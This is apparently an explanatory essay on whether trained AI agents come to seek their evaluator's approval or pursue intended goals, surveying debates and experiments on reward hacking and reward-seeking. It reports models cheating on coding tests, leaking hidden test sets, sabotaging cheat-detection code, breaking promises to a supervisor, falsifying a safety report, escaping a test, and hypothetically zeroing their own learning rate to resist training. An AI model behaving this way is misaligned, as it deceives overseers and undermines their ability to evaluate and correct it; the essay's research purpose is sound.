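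Foster objected to instrumental alignment in general during his debate with Shah. He supposed that researchers could read an agent's thoughts well enough to tell whenever it proposed a plan because the plan would fool the evaluator. They could then use an evaluation-seeking agent safely, but Foster thought it would be safe "only in a contingent way", since its good behaviour would depend on an external restraint that people had to maintain. The agent would not want the restraint to stay in place and would not use its intelligence to keep it there. He asked why anyone with such good tools would not use them to make the agent want the right thing instead.

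Turner has a similar complaint. He imagines someone who creates a superintelligent sociopath that cares only about making toasters, then arranges the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds. Such an arrangement may be possible, but he thinks trying it would be deeply unwise. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes likewise predicts that one proposed way of training AI would produce something like a sociopath, which cooperates while that serves its interests and turns on people as soon as it doesn't.

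Most people work under arrangements that are contingent in this sense. A cashier who cares only about his wages may be honest because the shop counts the till every night. The shop can accept this because he can steal only so much, he can't take over the shop, and the police are much stronger than he is. These limits would not hold for an agent that could outwit everyone who might restrain it. Foster's objection is therefore weak when the agent is limited, people can check its work, and its tricks would do little damage, and it gets stronger as each of these conditions fails. His question about using the same tools to give the agent a better goal assumes that the designers know which goal to give it. Shah replied that they often don't, and that they may instead want the agent to follow some process they approve of, such as doing a piece of scientific research and nothing else.

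## Whether giving the agent the goal directly avoids the problem

Foster prefers an agent that wants the right thing because he thinks less has to go right. Designers of a diamond agent that seeks good evaluations need an evaluator the agent can't exploit, and they need the agent to want that evaluator's approval. An agent that values diamonds directly has no evaluator to exploit, so its designers only need to make it want diamonds.

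One objection is that this count favours the outcome-valuing agent by assuming that it already has a correct concept of a diamond. Foster answers that the evaluation-seeking agent needs a correct concept too, of its evaluator. He sees no reason why "diamond", or even "helping", should be harder to grasp than what a particular person would say about a plan. Even if they are harder, he thinks the difference is small compared with the difficulty of building an evaluator that no plan can fool.

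Someone can trick the evaluation-seeking agent much as the zirconia dealer does, by showing it a faked video of its evaluator giving full marks. Even when the agent sees through such tricks, it gets the evaluator's genuine approval, which helps the designers only if the evaluator judged correctly.

Foster compares the two agents once their goals are in place, supposing for the sake of argument that the designers "magically" get whichever agent they specified.

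### Values that steer the search

Turner adds that values don't have to withstand every possible plan, as an evaluator must when an agent looks for whatever scores highest on it. Values influence which plans an agent thinks of and pursues, so the agent's search is not directed against them.

His example is a person who values candy. In his view, her valuing candy consists of thousands of small habits that past rewards have formed. When she sees candy, she reaches for it. When she is hungry and considering a plan that could get her candy, she makes getting it a subgoal. When she hears the word "candy" and is a little hungry, she salivates. If she lost this last habit, or if a different level of hunger triggered it, she would still value candy. But if something replaced her concept of candy with the concept of a flower, she would start eating flowers.

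None of these habits is a number she tries to maximize. A search for whatever makes the relevant neurons fire fastest would probably find some bizarre stimulus rather than a life with plenty of candy. She can still care about candy, because she never runs such a search.

An agent can still pursue the intended outcome when its value fails badly in some situations, if it knows about those situations and avoids them. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he abuses his wife. If he knows this about himself, he will avoid the house and try to change. Now suppose that reading a plan in full would trick an agent that values diamonds into giving the plan the highest rating it can represent. The agent first has to decide whether to read the plan. It predicts that being tricked would lead to few diamonds, so it rates reading the plan at −1 and thinks about something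 else.

This only works if the agent recognizes the danger in time. One commenter also doubted that the advantage comes from having no evaluator, since an evaluator that compared each plan with a billion graded examples would also survive the loss of a few of them. If the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent will find plans that it considers clever ways to make diamonds but that the programmer considers exploiting a loophole. The conflict seems to disappear only because the analysis leaves out the programmer.

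Another commenter argued that values stop being a loose collection of habits once an agent thinks hard enough about them. Suppose a pandemic closes the school of Turner's value-child, and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. His classroom habits are no use there, but he can cope by noticing that they all served hard work and making hard work an explicit goal. The danger is that an agent may summarize its values wrongly and can then maximize the resulting goal. For example, a kind person might reduce "don't kill", "cheer people up" and "be a good friend" to a utilitarian doctrine, then do terrible things in its name. The commenter expects a superintelligent agent to turn all its values into a single goal.

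Foster replied that an agent would adopt such a summary only if its existing values led it to, and that those values would also lead it to resist a summary that overrode them. He thinks few kind children grow up to abandon their early values for an ideology. Someone who values time with his family is unlikely to spend years working out a formula for that value before acting on it. This is reasonable evidence about people, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that can rewrite its own mind, which people can't do.

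A third commenter worried that slightly strengthening the candy value could suddenly make it worthwhile to kill everyone and take their candy. Turner agreed that some small changes will have abrupt effects and called this a key source of danger. He wants to learn which changes are harmless. His argument shows that values can be imperfect, but it doesn't establish how much imperfection is safe.

### The same difficulty during training

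Shah accepted that an agent with good values escapes Turner's argument, but asked how designers would get one. In the story of the two children, the mother simply makes value-child care about working hard. Shah asked why she wouldn't get an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This child enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He pursues his own goal without fooling anyone, but that goal matched what his mother wanted only while the courses were easy enough.

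In Shah's version of the diamond example, the agent produces a picture of diamonds during training. The designers mistake the picture for real diamonds and reward the agent, which learns to favour plans that produce pictures. Alternatively, the agent makes real diamonds because it is thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. The designers reward it, and it later fills the universe with clear quartz.

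The designers could have avoided the first mistake by inspecting the result more carefully. In the second case, they judged the result correctly and could have discovered their mistake only by examining the agent's reasoning.

Turner pointed out that an agent can lose one of the rules that make up its diamond value and still make diamonds. Shah agreed, but said he feared a different kind of error. If an agent's values direct all of its intelligence, an agent that values pictures of diamonds will use all of its intelligence to get pictures. It will pursue that wrong goal as hard as an evaluation-seeking agent would pursue a wrong score.

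Shah concluded that Foster had counted one difficulty twice. Designers who can't accurately judge what the model proposes will reward the wrong things and so fail to instil the goal. If they can judge it accurately, they already have a robust evaluator. Another participant had expressed Foster's count as a sum, in which i is the difficulty of instilling a goal and e the difficulty of building the evaluator:

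$$D_{\text{outcome-valuing}} = i, \qquad D_{\text{evaluation-seeking}} = i + e$$

Shah accepted the sum but estimated that e is close to zero for designers who have already dealt with i.

He called this argument very loose and pointed out a possible gap. An 80 percent solution to judging plans might be enough to instil a goal, while an evaluation-seeking agent might need one that is more than 99 percent reliable. He invited Foster to describe a way of instilling goals that would not also provide a robust evaluator, or a failure that could affect only evaluation-seeking agents.

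Rare errors can matter during training too, because rewards can make them common. Suppose an agent tries the picture trick once in 1,000 attempts, and each round of training raises the odds of the trick relative to honest work by 10 percent. The trick will be as common as honest work after

$$\frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.1} \approx 72 \text{ rounds}$$

The odds rise like this only if the trick scores higher than honest work. The evaluator therefore has to ensure, as before, that no trick scores higher than the best honest plan, but only for plans the agent tries in training. Shah seems right that both designs need accurate evaluation, but Foster may still be right that outcome-valuing agents need less of it.

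### Errors after training

An outcome-valuing agent relies less on good evaluation than an evaluation-seeking agent does, and how much less depends partly on what happens after training ends. The outcome-valuing agent needs good evaluation while its values are forming. If that succeeds, it can go on making diamonds by methods its designers can't judge. The evaluation-seeking agent needs an evaluator that withstands every plan it ever thinks of, even after it has become far more intelligent.

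*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* goes further and argues that scores hardly matter late in training. A superintelligent agent could secretly set its own learning rate to zero if it did not want training to change it, or choose its own rewards if it did. Turner suggests concentrating on early and middle training, when supervising the agent is easier, though he thinks it is still quite hard.

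Shah answered that it isn't obviously safe to let even an agent with good values become smarter. He expects that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through carelessness. An agent that avoids this will probably do so by reflecting on its values and considering beforehand how each change might affect them. A good evaluator would be just as careful, rejecting any plan that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. Designers would probably teach either system this caution from human examples and existing knowledge, so Shah sees no advantage for agents that value the outcome directly.

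However, a diamond agent that misjudges a change to itself has made a mistake it was trying to avoid, whereas an evaluation-seeking agent has a reason to look for harmful changes that its evaluator will consider safe. Shah's answer requires an evaluator too competent for the agent to trick, and Turner doubts that anyone can build one.

The evaluator may also know less than the agent. Suppose the agent proposes making a DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond. An evaluator that sees only this plan can't tell what the DNA is for, whereas an outcome-valuing agent judges the plan with the same knowledge it used to devise it. Shah agreed that this difference is real, but said a good evaluator would also see the agent's reasoning and perhaps its whole training history. In his view, designers also need this information to train an outcome-valuing agent, or they will reward pictures by mistake.

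### Whether the two agents differ only in what they rate

Turner sketched a program for an outcome-valuing agent. It starts with an empty plan, considers five changes at a time, and accepts the first that increases the number of diamonds it predicts. Shah thought this looked much like an evaluation-seeking agent, since the only change needed seemed to be rating plans by the output of the agent's diamond evaluator. Shah questioned why the evaluation-seeking agent should be so much more dangerous if the search stayed the same.

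Turner first accepted that this was the only change needed, then said he had left out that the two agents would also think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman, for example, rate plans differently, but different plans also occur to them because their concerns have led them to learn different things. An agent rewarded in training for getting high outputs from an evaluator will have learned a lot about that evaluator, and might readily think of studying its code. Turner would be surprised if an agent trained to want diamonds came up with that plan.

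Shah didn't dispute this, but said the comparison now depends on what training rewarded, which was his original question. Turner's argument had compared finished agents without explaining how training would produce them.

Turner then tried to summarize where they disagreed. The entries for Shah are his guesses:

| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Making an agent want high evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
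| Making an agent value the outcome | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from the first agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting good results from the second agent | Hard | Hard |

Shah replied that he still had no clear definition of evaluation-seeking. He wanted one that covered the systems Turner was warning against, such as approval-directed agents, but excluded Turner's own program. It also had to imply a high risk of disaster that outcome-valuing agents don't share. Turner offered several definitions and admitted that none was quite sufficient.

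### Reading the model's reasoning

Foster came to agree that both designs face a deeper problem, but he thought the problem was understanding why a model makes its decisions. If designers understood this during training, they could see which thoughts their rewards were strengthening. They would notice both the agent that wanted pictures and the one that wanted pretty rocks. Once an evaluation-seeking agent was in use, they could check whether it expected a high score only because it had found a flaw in the evaluator.

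He hoped this would spare designers from judging the plans themselves, which he considered close to hopeless. Plans branch in many directions and can leave decisions to successor systems. He thought that if a sufficiently capable agent is planning against you, you should expect it to win even if you examine its plan and can't see how.

Shah replied that reading a model's reasoning would count as accurately evaluating its plans. He meant that designers must reach the correct verdict, not that they must predict every consequence. If they can see that the AI made a plan to achieve their goals in the normal way, they can approve the plan without knowing exactly what it will do. This settled much of the disagreement. Foster conceded that outcome-valuing agents weren't obviously better, but still found them more promising on balance, because an evaluation-seeking agent would always need someone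 to restrain it.

Designers who don't know what they ultimately want may still prefer the evaluation-seeking agent. Shah gave the example of asking an AI to help people do better philosophy so that they can work out what they want. He thought outcome-valuing agents were poorly suited to this. He expected that some third design would probably be better, but of the two he would choose the evaluation-seeking agent.

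The case for his choice is that designers can revise an evaluator as they learn, whereas an agent that already values something has a reason to resist changes to that value. An agent could also value helping people work out what they want, but "helping" is far less precise than "diamond". One reader suggested that, without any trickery, an agent that valued humans might keep everyone alive but comatose, or kill them all and preserve their history.

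Shah would oversee training with the best evaluator available, without trying to make the agent seek high scores or have any other particular motive. An agent that ended up wanting high scores from a robust evaluator would seem acceptable to him. He thought most systems built in the near to medium term would probably want outcomes directly, and Turner agreed. But Turner wanted less research on unexploitable evaluators and more on how rewards change a network. Shah disagreed. He thought better ways of judging AI systems' work, such as having two systems debate, would also help designers instil the goals they want.

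### Splitting alignment into inner and outer parts

Turner also criticizes the broader strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function, training an AI on that function, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He thinks the first step is harder than alignment itself and that the last may be too. The middle step is based on the assumption that the training signal must express the goal. But someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, though that is not what the trainer ultimately wants.

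According to Turner's essay, an agent that values the outer objective's output certainly does not share its designers' basis for decisions. It will be aligned with them only if the designers achieve "objective robustness", by which he means that the agent has to make diamonds to get high evaluations. Hubinger uses the term to compare what the agent appears to pursue with the outer objective. An agent that fools its evaluator to get a perfect score could have objective robustness in Hubinger's sense, but not in Turner's.

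Turner's main evidence that designers don't need this strategy comes from people. The human brain has circuits that produce reward, but people do not generally live to activate them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is certainly not doing so. By contrast, a woman in a 1986 medical case did optimize this reward. Doctors had placed an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain, and she found that it also gave her erotic pleasure. She spent whole days stimulating herself, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

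Turner infers that human values are inner alignment failures, because they differ from the reward that shaped them. Insisting on solving inner alignment therefore rules out the only process known to have produced human values. He estimates that this is about one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds of his view, so someone who thought it and its rival equally likely would now give it a probability of two-thirds.

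The evidence for this modest claim shows that a mind shaped by reward can value things other than reward, but not that designers can choose which things. People with much the same reward circuits can grow up kind or cruel. One reviewer of the essay accepted that loss functions only shape a network and don't determine its goal, but thought this made alignment harder because designers have even less control over the result. Turner said he would become more pessimistic about understanding this process if experiments had not confirmed any insights from it within about a year.

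### Looser versions of the split

Some of the people Turner was criticizing held weaker views than the one he attacked. Christiano told him that a reward need not capture the value of an action exactly, as long as the two correlate in the states the agent can reach and the agent can't predict where they differ. Hubinger had already said that the terminology presumes designers should find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes it, and had called this "our biggest mistake." He privately gave Turner another definition, under which the model should have the goal the loss function describes, so if the function rewards collecting gold coins, the model should want gold coins.

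Turner tested this definition on an agent that solves mazes while its trainer watches through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin. The agent could fool the trainer by replacing the glass with a convincing video, but an agent that wants gold coins has no reason to. Turner wrote out how he thought Hubinger would respond, and Hubinger called it a reasonable representation. According to that response, the trainer need not worry about such tricks in principle, but would probably need more reward data in practice to prevent the agent from learning to want silver coins as well, and perhaps to discourage deception. This is close to Shah's position, since the agent can pursue the goal directly but the designers still have to evaluate carefully enough to instil it.

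Daniel Ziegler described a version that requires guarantees that the designers can evaluate every training situation that the AI can understand, and that the AI will make at least an adequate decision in every situation it meets in use. Turner thinks both requirements are too strong, and that pursuing the second could damage a good agent. Suppose an AI cares about people, and its trainers make it believe that someone outside the laboratory will die if it stops to ask permission to leave. It leaves to help, and they penalize it for leaving without permission. The next time it thinks someone is dying, it will be less likely to help. Turner calls this concern mostly theoretical.

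### Specifying the reward and learning a good enough policy

A reformulation from December 2022, for which its proposer credits John Wentworth, keeps two steps but drops the requirement that the agent adopt the objective. *Reward specification* means finding a function J that scores whole policies, such that any policy with a nearly optimal score is acceptable. *Adequate policy learning* means finding such a policy. Together they give

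$$J(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi \text{ is acceptable}$$

The first step is to show that the implication holds, and the second is to show that the policy π meets the condition on its left side. This avoids the ambiguity that troubled Christiano, because J only ranks systems and no system has to want a high rank. The agent's own goal matters only because it helps explain why the second step is hard. Training covers few situations, and a capable agent with the wrong goal can do great harm in the others.

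The proposer argues that inner alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for an acceptable policy. An exact computer copy of a very ethical person would contain all sorts of goals and still be safe, while an agent with the right goal could remove the oxygen from the atmosphere because it forgot that people need it. The proposer also distrusts detectors that look for bad goals inside a network, because another network could behave identically but encode its goal in a form the detector misses. This possibility counts against Foster's hope of relying on a model's reasoning too, at least if designers use the detector to guide training.

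Turner objected that some policies will do harm and still score well on J. The proposer agreed that this is possible, but would count it as a failure of reward specification. J has to score a policy's behaviour in every situation, including ones that never come up in training, so the designers need a mathematical model of the world. They then have to prove that the policy does well in that model, which nobody knows how to do for a highly capable system acting in the real world.

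Another participant worried that an agent might tell the model from reality and misbehave only in reality. The proposer suggested that the added risk is limited by how much the two differ. For a fixed policy, let δ be the *total variation distance* between the histories it produces in the model and in the world, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then

$$P_{\text{world}}(\text{failure}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{failure}) + \delta$$

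If δ is 1 percent, the real risk is at most one percentage point higher than the model predicts. But if the real world always contains some detail that the model never does, δ is 100 percent and the formula guarantees nothing, however small the detail. An agent that notices the detail could behave perfectly in the model and do something else in the real world.

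## What trained models turn out to pursue

The case against evaluation-seeking agents matters in practice only if training produces them. Turner doubted that it usually would, and explained why in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If eating pizza is rewarding, a reward optimizer would choose the reward alone over the pizza alone.

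His argument starts from how reinforcement learning changes a network. In the simplest methods of the kind he discusses, the agent takes an action a in a situation s and receives a reward R. The learning algorithm then changes the network's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

α is a fixed step size, and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. If the agent earns a reward of 2 instead of 1 for putting away trash, the parameters move twice as far in the same direction. R appears only in the update, so the network doesn't need to represent it.

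Someone who goes out for pizza may be thinking that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see his friends. When the pizza activates his brain's reward circuits, these thoughts become more likely to guide him next time. If he went because he expected the circuits to fire, that thought would grow stronger, and he would come to care more about reward itself. Turner thinks agents mostly think about the task before they think about reward, so they learn to care about the task first. By the time such an agent understands that a button controls its reward, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could change what the agent cares about.

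Certain learning algorithms provably arrive at the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to contradict this. But the proofs rely on very thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if the proofs applied to people, and the most rewarding thing available were a drug on the other side of the world, everyone would end up travelling there to take it.

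Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but this does not mean that they want reward. Evolution similarly favoured creatures that passed on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. If an agent gets reward exactly when it makes diamonds, training favours wanting diamonds just as strongly as wanting reward.

Turner acknowledges that agents may care about reward to some extent. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. If pleasure resembles reward, which he leaves open, people are closer to being reward optimizers than his main argument suggests.

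### Objections to Turner's argument

Some systems do aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) cites the writer Gwern, who argued against Turner that this is true of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI aims at reward, and in a note added in 2023 he limits his essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so his narrower claim still covers an important case.

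Before reinforcement learning begins, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including text about rewards, tests and graders. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about the evaluator from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since withdrawn his argument that agents would learn to care about other things before they knew about reward, and he considers reward optimizers more likely than he did then. His comparison with evolution is also less persuasive for language models, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal.

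Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning alone will not produce a system that both interferes with its reward signal and chooses reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied settings. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a model step by step from flattery to rewriting its own reward function, and the model took the last step in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. This result supports his prediction, but the experiment would not detect a model that pursues a high score without tampering.

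Training on a wide range of tasks may also favour wanting reward. Turner noted that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, each task strengthens its own habits, but both could strengthen an interest in reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that training strengthens the general aim of getting reward whenever a model has no suitable habit for an unfamiliar training task but can work out what would score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward is a simple goal and that an agent can pursue it without unnecessary reasoning about means. However, Mallen and Shlegeris concede that developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one narrower aim for each kind would do nearly as well.

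Part of the dispute comes from the ambiguity that troubled Christiano. Turner objected to a talk in which he thought Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, claimed that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward. A commenter suggested that Bengio may have meant only that the training procedure looks for a policy with high reward, which Turner does not deny. Olli Järviniemi, who had praised Turner's essay in a review, later clarified that the essay shows only that it is not true by definition that models seek reward, and is compatible with models that do. He thought it quite possible that models would come to care a great deal about high reward, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on software tests.

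### Training a model to please its evaluator

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to please reward models. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing all of the biases, and then trained it to act on most of them. The model also began to act on biases that it had only read about. Separate habits would not explain this, since the model had never practised those behaviours. The experiment shows that a language model can learn a general aim of pleasing its evaluator and apply it to new information, but not how often ordinary training produces this aim.

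Documents can also change a model's behaviour by giving it something to imitate. In a study published on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic trained models on two sets of invented documents that gave opposite accounts of whether language models cheat for reward. Training on the accounts of models that cheat made a model more inclined to cheat. Researchers testing whether a model seeks reward therefore have to tell it what evaluators like without also telling it how models behave.

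### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in its own training. They first gave it documents or instructions describing ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded these tricks. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time.

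A model that had learned only some tricks, or only to want high scores on coding tasks, would have no obvious reason to do this. As a remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated nearly all the time and received the same rewards for it, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that rewarding cheating strengthens a model's willingness to ignore its instructions when they prohibit cheating, but not when they permit it.

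Ordinary safety training in conversations made the model behave well there, but it still misbehaved in some other tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite later work in which inoculation prompting hid bad behaviour that reappeared in particular contexts. The documents and instructions had also pointed the model towards the tricks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would find them unaided.

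Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, made a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. Each coding problem included a wrong test case, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. They used prompts that encouraged the model to cheat, but kept only the answers that solved the problem properly. They then removed the encouragement from the prompts and trained the model on those answers. They report that this can increase cheating even on new problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

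The final set contained only 146 answers. The researchers read many of them and removed two or three disguised cheats that an automatic judge had missed. The remaining answers were honest, but the reasoning before them often showed an interest in the tests. Half of these passages mentioned a test case, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent pointed out that one test was wrong.

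Training apparently strengthened some of this reasoning along with the answers it led to. The experiment used supervised training on selected answers, not live rewards, and the researchers set out to produce the effect. Still, designers who score every outcome correctly may strengthen reasoning they would not approve of. Shah's argument that accurate evaluation is enough to instil a goal avoids this problem only because he counts reading the model's reasoning as part of evaluation.

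### Changing what a model believes about its evaluator

In the most direct test so far, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research apply the one-feature method to a model's beliefs. They change what the model believes its evaluator rewards and see whether its behaviour follows. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it does. The term is broader than "evaluation-seeking" because it includes models that please the evaluator only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

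Stating the evaluator's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize the test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between the evaluator and users as a test and wrote code the way the users wanted. It may have cared about users, or it may have thought the real evaluator would reward siding with them. The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that presented the evaluator's preference as fact. These documents described only what the evaluator rewards, so they gave the models no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

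Changing one belief was not enough to identify the model's goal either. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required programmers to build lists with comprehensions, a compact notation. The model concluded that the leadership wanted comprehensions too. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might copy the evaluator's preference because it assumes that users share it.

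To rule this out, the researchers put the evaluator in conflict with someone else. They train one copy of a model to believe that the evaluator prefers comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy to believe the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use comprehensions, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

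A positive value means that the model sides with the evaluator. Log-odds allow comparisons between features that were initially common and those that were rare. The researchers also used two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They set the evaluator against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents.

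The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the evaluator, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, swapping the evaluator's and the users' preferences changed the rate at which the first version used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The method usually identified whom a version had learned to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the evaluator. The original model had already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training had not fully overcome this. Comparing versions of a model is therefore more informative than any single reading.

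### Results for o3 and for models that cheat

Højmark and colleagues then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a long reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more strongly with the evaluator against each of the other authorities. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. If the later snapshots had simply absorbed the documents better, all the conflicts should have changed by a similar amount. The shift toward the evaluator was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two other sets.

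Style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish some code, and a supervisor will grant it the necessary rights only if it promises not to use that tool. The documents described an evaluator that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

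| Snapshot of o3 | If it believes the evaluator rewards finishing the task | If it believes the evaluator rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the evaluator rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. Its behaviour did change when it learned that the evaluator rewards honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership now supposedly preferred it to finish the task. In one transcript from the other condition, the model recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, made the promise and broke it. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify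 a safety report.

Redwood Research supplied two further models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by altering the test files. On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the evaluator's preference for comprehensions or loops by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so a narrow habit of altering them doesn't explain the increase. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and talked about it more openly.

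These results are stronger evidence than a model's remarks about graders, but the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so if the method finds nothing in a new model, the set-up may be at fault. The extra training could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. As a partial check on random variation, the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model. The rates ranged only from 82 to 86 percent, but any two runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents.

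### Reasoning about graders

Models sometimes write that they are trying to please a grader. In tests designed to reveal this, the early and late snapshots of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at graders in 39 to 42 percent. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but hidden data attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

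Such remarks are hard to interpret. In a model's output, "reward" may refer only to doing well, or the model may be repeating text about AI systems from its training data. Its stated reasoning doesn't always match what it does, and it can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

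A commenter on the forum version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). According to the card, unspoken awareness of a grader was common in some coding tasks, especially those that were easy to exploit. This awareness usually seemed to be a passive belief, but sometimes the model appeared to act to satisfy the grader. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal representation of being graded, the model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage.

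These were mostly superficial habits of style and presentation, and the researchers saw no sharp rise in misbehaviour. Making the training tasks look more like ordinary use also changed some of the habits, although it reduced awareness of the grader only modestly. The representation therefore affects behaviour somewhat, but it can't be the only cause of the habits.

### Why cheating does not settle the motive

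Cheating makes it harder to measure even what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. Its time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

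Suppose a model completes 40 percent of eight-hour tasks honestly, passes another 25 percent by cheating and fails the rest. If cheating counts as success, it passes 65 percent, so its time horizon is longer than eight hours. If cheating counts as failure, it passes 40 percent, so its time horizon is shorter. If the evaluators discard the cheating attempts, it passes 40 out of 75, or about 53 percent. The evaluators can't tell from any of these figures why the model cheated.

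In August 2026, METR reported that a group of AI agents that had broken out of a test seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked. An agent might want this because it wants a high score for its own sake, because a high score would help it achieve something else, or because training has taught it to look for the scorer at the start of every task.

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model explains why these three motives are so hard to distinguish in training. It treats an AI system as a collection of computations that influence its actions, and assumes that a computation gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. Suppose an AI writes a program and gets one point of reward for each test the program passes, but one of the ten tests is wrong. An AI that wants to write correct code gets 9 points. An AI can get 10 if it wants reward,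 if it wants people to keep using it so that it can pursue some distant goal, or if it has a habit of producing whatever output a wrong test checks for. All three earn the same reward, so training favours them over the intended motive but doesn't distinguish between them.

Other influences may therefore decide which motive develops. Wanting reward is simple and applies to every task. Many distant goals would make an agent seek reward as a means, so one of them may be likely to arise. Habits are faster to act on because they require no reasoning about reward. One motive can also turn into another. An agent that pursues reward only as a means may never do anything else in training, so the reasoning that connects reward to its original goal may fade until the agent wants reward for its own sake.

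Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge limits to the behavioral selection model. Real training doesn't produce perfectly rewarded behaviour, partly because AI models never try some of the tricks that would be rewarded. If an AI model is caught cheating early in training, it may never try a subtler way of cheating later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the analysis leaves out how an AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them.

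### Tests that would separate the motives

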